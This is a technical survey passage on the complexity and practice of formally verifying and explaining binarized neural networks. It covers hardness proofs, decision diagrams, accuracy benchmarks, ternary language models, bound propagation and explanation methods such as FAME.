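Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an input's robustness exceeds k flips is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here, the certificate is an input within k flips that gets the other label. Their proof starts from a standard coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a formula f over n variables, written as conjunctions joined by "or", is always true.

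A program that could tell whether robustness exceeds n + 1 could also decide whether a Boolean function f of n variables is always true. It would check the function "f or v", where v is a new variable. If f is always true, so is "f or v", and every input has infinite robustness. If f is false somewhere, "f or v" takes both values, and every input is within n + 1 flips of a change because there are only n + 1 variables. The result also applies to BNNs, because a BNN with one hidden layer can encode any CNF formula and negating a function leaves its robustness unchanged.

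Counterexamples to robustness are always short, but proofs of robustness may not be. Unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect, some robust networks have no short proof in any efficiently checkable format. A better proof checker would not help with these networks, because reading the proof would take too long.

Average robustness is even harder to compute. If f is a CNF formula and v is a new variable, flipping v makes the function "f and v" false wherever it is true. Each input that makes the function true therefore has robustness 1, and the sum of their robustness equals the number of solutions of f. This makes computing the average PP-hard. For the running example, which has six solutions, the sum is 6.

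Some questions require more than counting, such as whether any setting of ten chosen pixels would make the network classify most of the resulting images as a 7. Shi and colleagues note that SDDs with further restrictions can answer these questions in linear time. Compiling a network into such an SDD is still hard, since a compiler that always ran in polynomial time would make counting take only polynomial time too.

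Compiling a single neuron with real weights is already NP-hard, as is deciding whether one of its inputs ever affects its output. For example, if a neuron fires when 3A + 5B + 9C + E ≥ 12, input E makes a difference only if some of the weights 3, 5 and 9 add up to exactly 11. None do, so E never affects the output. With hundreds of many-digit weights, this check becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With weights of −1 and +1, the check is easy because the only possible sums are small integers.

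A neuron may classify accurately without weights so precise that its OBDD is too large to build. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Rounding the weights to one digit gave about 97.8% accuracy, and two digits gave 98.6%. The OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to build it ran out of memory.

### Why practice can be easier than the worst case

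Assuming P differs from NP, the hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network. They do not imply that trained networks are hard to analyze, because the networks in the proofs encode arbitrary logic formulas, while training produces networks with a different structure. Yang and colleagues' solver took at most 75 seconds on each of the 960 robustness queries they ran.

A network's structure can also make exact analysis easier, as in the convolutional networks that Shi and colleagues compiled. Each of the 49 neurons in the first layer takes nine pixels as input, each of the nine neurons in the second layer takes four bits, and the output neuron takes nine bits, so no neuron needs a large diagram.

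The difficulty of exact analysis also depends on the question. Darwiche points out that finding one abductive explanation for a linear classifier with n inputs, such as a single neuron, takes about n·log n steps, although compiling the neuron is NP-hard. A program can sort the inputs by how far each could lower the sum, then let them vary in that order until freeing another could change the output.

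A neuron fires when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the sum is 2.10, which exceeds the threshold by 1.58. Letting B vary could lower the sum by 0.95, C by 1.05 and A by 1.15. If B varies, the remaining margin of 0.63 is too small to let A or C vary too, so the explanation is A = 1 and C = 0. Finding a shortest explanation, by contrast, is hard even for decision trees.

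Solving times are still unpredictable. As the previous section showed, changing only a network's thresholds can increase the time for a query from milliseconds to more than an hour.

### The largest networks analysed so far

The table lists the largest networks in the work covered so far, by task:

| Task | Network | What the answer covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, convolutional | 32 × 32 colour images, four convolutional and three fully connected layers | One image, changes up to 8/255 | Jia and Rinard |
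| Robustness, fully connected | 784 inputs, 1,100 hidden neurons, mostly zero weights | One image, up to 20 grey levels | Narodytska and colleagues |
| Robustness with a checked proof | 100 inputs, up to 400 hidden neurons | One image, a few flips | Yang and colleagues |
| Approximate count with a certificate | 100 inputs, up to 400 hidden neurons | One image, a few flips | Yang and colleagues |
| Decision diagram and exact count | 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons | One image, up to five flips | Zhang and colleagues |
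| Decision diagram, binarized weights | 36 inputs, 25 hidden neurons | All inputs | Zhang and colleagues |
| Decision diagram, real weights | 256 inputs, 59 neurons in small patches | All inputs | Shi and colleagues |
| Abductive explanation from a solver | 784 inputs, 128 hidden spiking neurons | One image, any values for free pixels | Kar and colleagues |
| Exact SHAP scores | 13 inputs, 13 hidden neurons | One input, averages over all others | Bertossi and León |

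The order roughly follows the complexity results. Exact methods have answered yes-or-no questions about one image on the largest networks, but questions about all inputs only on the smallest. The decision diagram of a convolutional network is an exception because each neuron in that network has so few inputs. Exact analysis may work on larger networks than these, since most groups tested only a few architectures and some used older solvers.

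Networks for everyday photographs are far larger. The standard benchmark is ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks usually take each photograph as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 input values, 192 times as many as an MNIST image has. One early layer of ResNet-18, a modest network by today's standards, has 200,704 neurons with 576 inputs each, or about 116 million connections. By comparison, the small MNIST network that Jia and Rinard verified in milliseconds had about 72,000 connections after they made it sparse.

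### Accuracy on ImageNet

*XNOR-Net* (2016) was an early test of how binarization affects accuracy on ImageNet, using AlexNet, a network from 2012. Binarizing only the weights did not reduce accuracy, but binarizing the activations as well reduced it by about 12 percentage points. The original BNN design did much worse on the same network, with 27.9% accuracy. However, *1 bit is all we need* (2025) cites 41.8% for a 2016 BNN, so XNOR-Net's improvement over the original design may be smaller than it looks.

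Later designs closed most of the gap. The highest ImageNet accuracy for a binarized network appears to be the 80.57% that *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (2022) reports for BNext-XL. Most other binarized networks at the time were still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18.

Recent accuracy gains are small. *SURGE* (2026) improved a binarized ResNet-18 by 0.2 to 0.6 points over an earlier method. *Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) changed the activations of BinaryViT, a binarized vision transformer, and gained less than 0.1 points in a single run.

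| Network | One-bit parts | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.6% |
| AlexNet | weights | 56.8% |
| AlexNet, XNOR-Net | most weights and activations | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.74% |
| BNext-18 | most weights and activations | 68.4% |
| BNext-XL | most weights and activations | 80.57% |
| BinaryViT | most weights and activations | 59.95% |

Designers conventionally leave the first convolution, which processes the input image, and the final classifier in higher precision. Gupta and colleagues list scaling factors and real-valued shortcuts among the additions that recover accuracy in modern BNNs. Such a network is still a Boolean function on a finite set of inputs, but its neurons no longer just count true literals, so the compact encodings do not apply to them directly.

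### Which additions break the count

If a sign function follows a fixed scaling factor, the encoder can fold the factor into the threshold, as it does with the constants of batch normalization. XNOR-Net also has a second factor, β, that depends on the size of the current activations, so the threshold changes with the input. Removing β lowers accuracy on AlexNet by less than one point, which seems a small loss in exchange for a fixed threshold.

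Real-valued shortcuts, which add one block's real-valued sum to the next block's, are harder to encode. If the blocks have scales 0.3 and 0.2 and counts s1 and s2, the next sign function tests whether 0.3·s1 + 0.2·s2 reaches a threshold, so literals from the first block weigh more than those from the second. After ten blocks, one comparison can contain ten different weights. A pseudo-Boolean solver accepts such inequalities once they have integer coefficients, but a plain cardinality encoding does not.

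Some additions can keep the count intact, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, which compares each sum with several thresholds and passes on all the resulting bits. A neuron with five inputs might output "at least 2" and "at least 4". A sequential counter built for the higher threshold already computes both bits, so the second one needs no new counter.

On CIFAR10, a binarized VGG-16 network with two thresholds per sum reached 91.24% accuracy with 14.4 million parameters, while an ordinary version reached 90.60% with 18.4 million. Gupta and colleagues did not try to verify these networks. Their vision transformer version would be harder to encode because it passes on a clipped 32-bit copy of the sum along with the bits.

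### Language models with ternary weights

Language models use ternary weights (−1, 0 and +1) on a much larger scale. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) measured 29 such models in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*. Developers trained some from scratch, including BitNet with 2 billion parameters and BitCPM-CANN with up to 8 billion. Others are conversions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each word. Between 30% and 51% of the weights are zero.

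The quality of these models depends on their training as well as their size. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 8 billion parameters, in which using full precision for about 90% of training, then switching to few-bit weights, worked better than using few-bit weights throughout. However, *1 bit is all we need* describes one-bit models as less accurate on complex tasks.

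An exact encoder can handle zero weights by dropping their inputs, but the activations are harder to encode because they are not binary. The programs that Georganas and colleagues describe compute with 8-bit or 16-bit activations. Suppose a neuron takes 4,096 8-bit activations as input. A thermometer code uses 255 bits for each activation, so the neuron has more than a million literals. Its output also has many levels, so the neuron needs up to 255 thresholds instead of one.

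Many models also have a separate real-valued scale for each group of 128 weights. A neuron with 4,096 inputs has 32 such groups, and literals from different groups can have different weights.

Normalization causes another problem. Batch normalization uses constants from training, but language models typically divide each activation by the root mean square of the whole vector it belongs to. For a positive threshold t, the test "x1 divided by the root mean square is at least t" becomes

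x1 > 0 and n·x1² ≥ t²·(x1² + … + xn²).

The threshold for x1 now depends on every other activation, and the condition contains squares of variables, so the encoder cannot compute a fixed k in advance.

Attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different words, multiplies activations by each other instead of by fixed weights. It compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others to get scores, turns the scores into proportions with exponentials, and averages the value vectors in those proportions.

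*BinaryAttention* (2026) binarizes the queries and keys in vision transformers. Its largest model, with the other parts quantized by a separate method, reaches 83.55% accuracy on ImageNet. With one-bit queries and keys, each comparison is a count of matching bits, which suits a SAT solver better than real-valued arithmetic. But checking whether two bits match takes an XNOR of two variables, and a typical vision transformer with 197 positions, 64 bits per vector, 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer would need about 358 million of them. The exponentials and the averaging in attention would still be real-valued.

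Yang and colleagues name large binarized vision and language models as a goal for certified reasoning. They say earlier combinatorial methods could handle only "toy-sized" BNNs, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. Even with faster solvers, a ternary language model would first need a different encoding.

### A binarized copy and its original

A property proved for a binarized copy of an accurate real-valued network may not hold for the original. Suppose a neuron in the original fires when 0.4·A + 1.2·B − 1.1·C ≥ 0.52. Keeping only the signs of the weights gives a copy that fires when A + B − C ≥ 0.52, which means "at least 2 of A, B and not-C". When only A is 1, the copy fires but the original does not.

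At the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, both the original neuron and its copy fire. The copy is provably robust against one flip, because at least two of its three literals stay true. But if B changes to 0, the original's sum drops from 1.6 to 0.4 and it stops firing, so the proof, though correct for the copy, doesn't apply to the original.

Similar test accuracy is weak evidence that two networks agree. BNext-18 is 68.4% accurate and the ordinary ResNet-18 is 69.74% accurate. Given only these figures, they could label anywhere from about 1% to 62% of the test images differently. Their agreement on altered images, which a robustness proof has to cover, could be even lower. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that an explanation's guarantee need not hold for the original model if it was computed on a simpler substitute.

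Transferring a result from the BNN copy to the original real-valued network requires a proof that both choose the same label on every input in the region. A bound on the difference between their scores also suffices if it is smaller than the gap between the copy's best and second-best classes. Either proof requires a tool that can handle the real-valued network. For a single robustness query, it is usually simpler to use that tool on the original. An agreement proof could be worthwhile if many later questions, such as counts, concern the same region. Deploying the BNN itself removes the need to transfer results.

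### Bounds for real-valued networks

Many verifiers for real-valued networks compute bounds on each neuron instead of encoding the network exactly. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its hidden neurons compute p = max(0, x1 + x2) and q = max(0, x1 − x2), and its two class scores are p + q and p − q.

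Interval arithmetic gives p between 0.2 and 1.2 and q between 0 and 0.5, so the first score lies between 0.2 and 1.7. The true maximum is 1.4, because p reaches 1.2 only when both inputs are at their highest, and q is then 0.2. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, although they depend on the same inputs.

Such bounds are sound but incomplete. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no counterexample exists, but if the ranges overlap, one may or may not exist. More advanced tools use linear bounds, which preserve some of the dependence between neurons, and split the problem into cases if the bounds are inconclusive.

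Bounds on neuron values are more useful for ordinary networks than for binarized ones. If a neuron's sum lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the usual activation function, max(0, z), gives an output between 0 and 0.01. The sign function used in binarized networks could give either −1 or +1, so even a tiny uncertainty in the sum can leave the output completely undetermined.

Real-valued CIFAR10 networks now reach much higher verifiable accuracy than BNNs (see the previous section), but the tools that verify them do not count failures, and some have given wrong answers in competitions. ImageNet also remains difficult for these tools. Boumazouza and colleagues cite work in which even networks trained for robustness had provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

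### Explanations without binarization

Gomes and colleagues use interval bounds to speed up exact abductive explanations. For each input feature, their program first checks whether the bounds alone prove that the feature can be dropped from the explanation. If not, it passes the tighter bounds to an optimization solver, which decides. The explanation is therefore still correct and subset-minimal.

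For the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.2 in the example above, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. If x2 varies, the first score is at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, so the program drops x2 from the explanation without calling the solver. If x1 varies instead, the ranges overlap, so the program calls the solver, which finds that the scores tie whenever x1 is at most 0.2. The method requires the first score to be strictly higher, so x1 must stay fixed and the explanation is x1 = 0.7.

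The networks had three to eight layers with at most 16 neurons each. On a 784-input network with six layers of eight neurons, the new method took 2,513 seconds to explain 20 MNIST images, or about two minutes per image, while the old method took 9,171 seconds. On some smaller networks, the new method was slower than the old one.

Gomes and colleagues write that computing bounds and simplifying constraints adds minimal overhead, but the solver accounts for only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds. Almost all the rest must therefore be overhead, which a better implementation might reduce considerably.

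FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, handles larger networks but does not guarantee exact minimality. It uses linear bounds to free many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately and then freeing them all would be unsound, because changing two pixels together can change the label even if changing either one alone does not. In the running example, the input 110 keeps its label if either x1 or x2 changes, but not if both do.

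FAME therefore gives each wrong class a budget, which is how far its score can rise relative to the right one before the guarantee fails. Each pixel has a cost for each class. The appendix works through a case with two wrong classes:

| Pixel | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

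The program first frees pixel 3, which has the smallest share. It can then free pixel 1, because the totals of 5 and 11 are within budget. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the total for class 1 to 12, above its budget, so pixel 2 stays fixed. With a single wrong class, this is the same sorting method that explains a single neuron. Finding the best selection is NP-hard when there are several wrong classes, but the greedy choice came within nine pixels of the optimum on average.

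The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary at once. FAME therefore starts by letting only a limited number of pixels change, frees a group of pixels, recomputes the bounds, and repeats. The repetition matters most in deep networks. On ResNet-2B, a CIFAR10 network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, a single round freed about 5 of 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card.

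Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 free pixels for the full method, even though its added last step can only free more pixels. They do not explain the drop, but the two averages may cover different images. Exact tools ran out of time or memory on this network.

FAME was compared with VERIX+, an exact tool, on smaller networks. For a convolutional MNIST network, VERIX+ took 57 seconds and kept 160 pixels on average, while FAME took 6 seconds and kept 122. Running VERIX+ on FAME's result removed about nine more pixels. For a fully connected traffic sign network, however, FAME kept more values than VERIX+ (333 versus 313).

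Besides minimality, FAME's guarantee is also weaker because it holds only if each free pixel's brightness changes by at most 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR10. The BNN explanations in the table of largest networks hold for any values of the free pixels. A pixel that FAME frees could therefore still change the label if it went from black to white.

### Mixed networks and logic gates

Amir and colleagues extended the SMT-based verifier Marabou to support sign functions, so that it can verify networks that combine binarized and real-valued layers. SMT solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, and Marabou handles sums as linear inequalities over real numbers. It accepts real-valued inputs and layers without a thermometer code. When a neuron's sign is undecided, Marabou can split the problem into two cases, one with output +1 and one with output −1, so the number of cases can double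 with every undecided neuron.

Marabou did not prove robustness for any image on the traffic sign networks of Postovan and Erașcu, which have up to 1.8 million parameters, though a proof was possible for few of the queries. The real-valued arithmetic also brings back the rounding problems that strict BNNs mostly avoid.

A designer can instead replace neurons with small logic gates or truth tables. A network of two-input gates is already a Boolean circuit. An AND gate can be encoded in three clauses and an XOR gate in four, with no auxiliary variables. A truth table with nine inputs needs at most 512 clauses, one per row. It can represent any function of those inputs, whereas a binarized neuron can only compare a count with a threshold.

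The guarantee for a network of two-input logic gates is as exact as for a strict BNN. But because each gate takes only two inputs, an output that depends on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image needs at least 783 gates in at least ten layers. The hardness results still apply, since every CNF formula is a network of gates.
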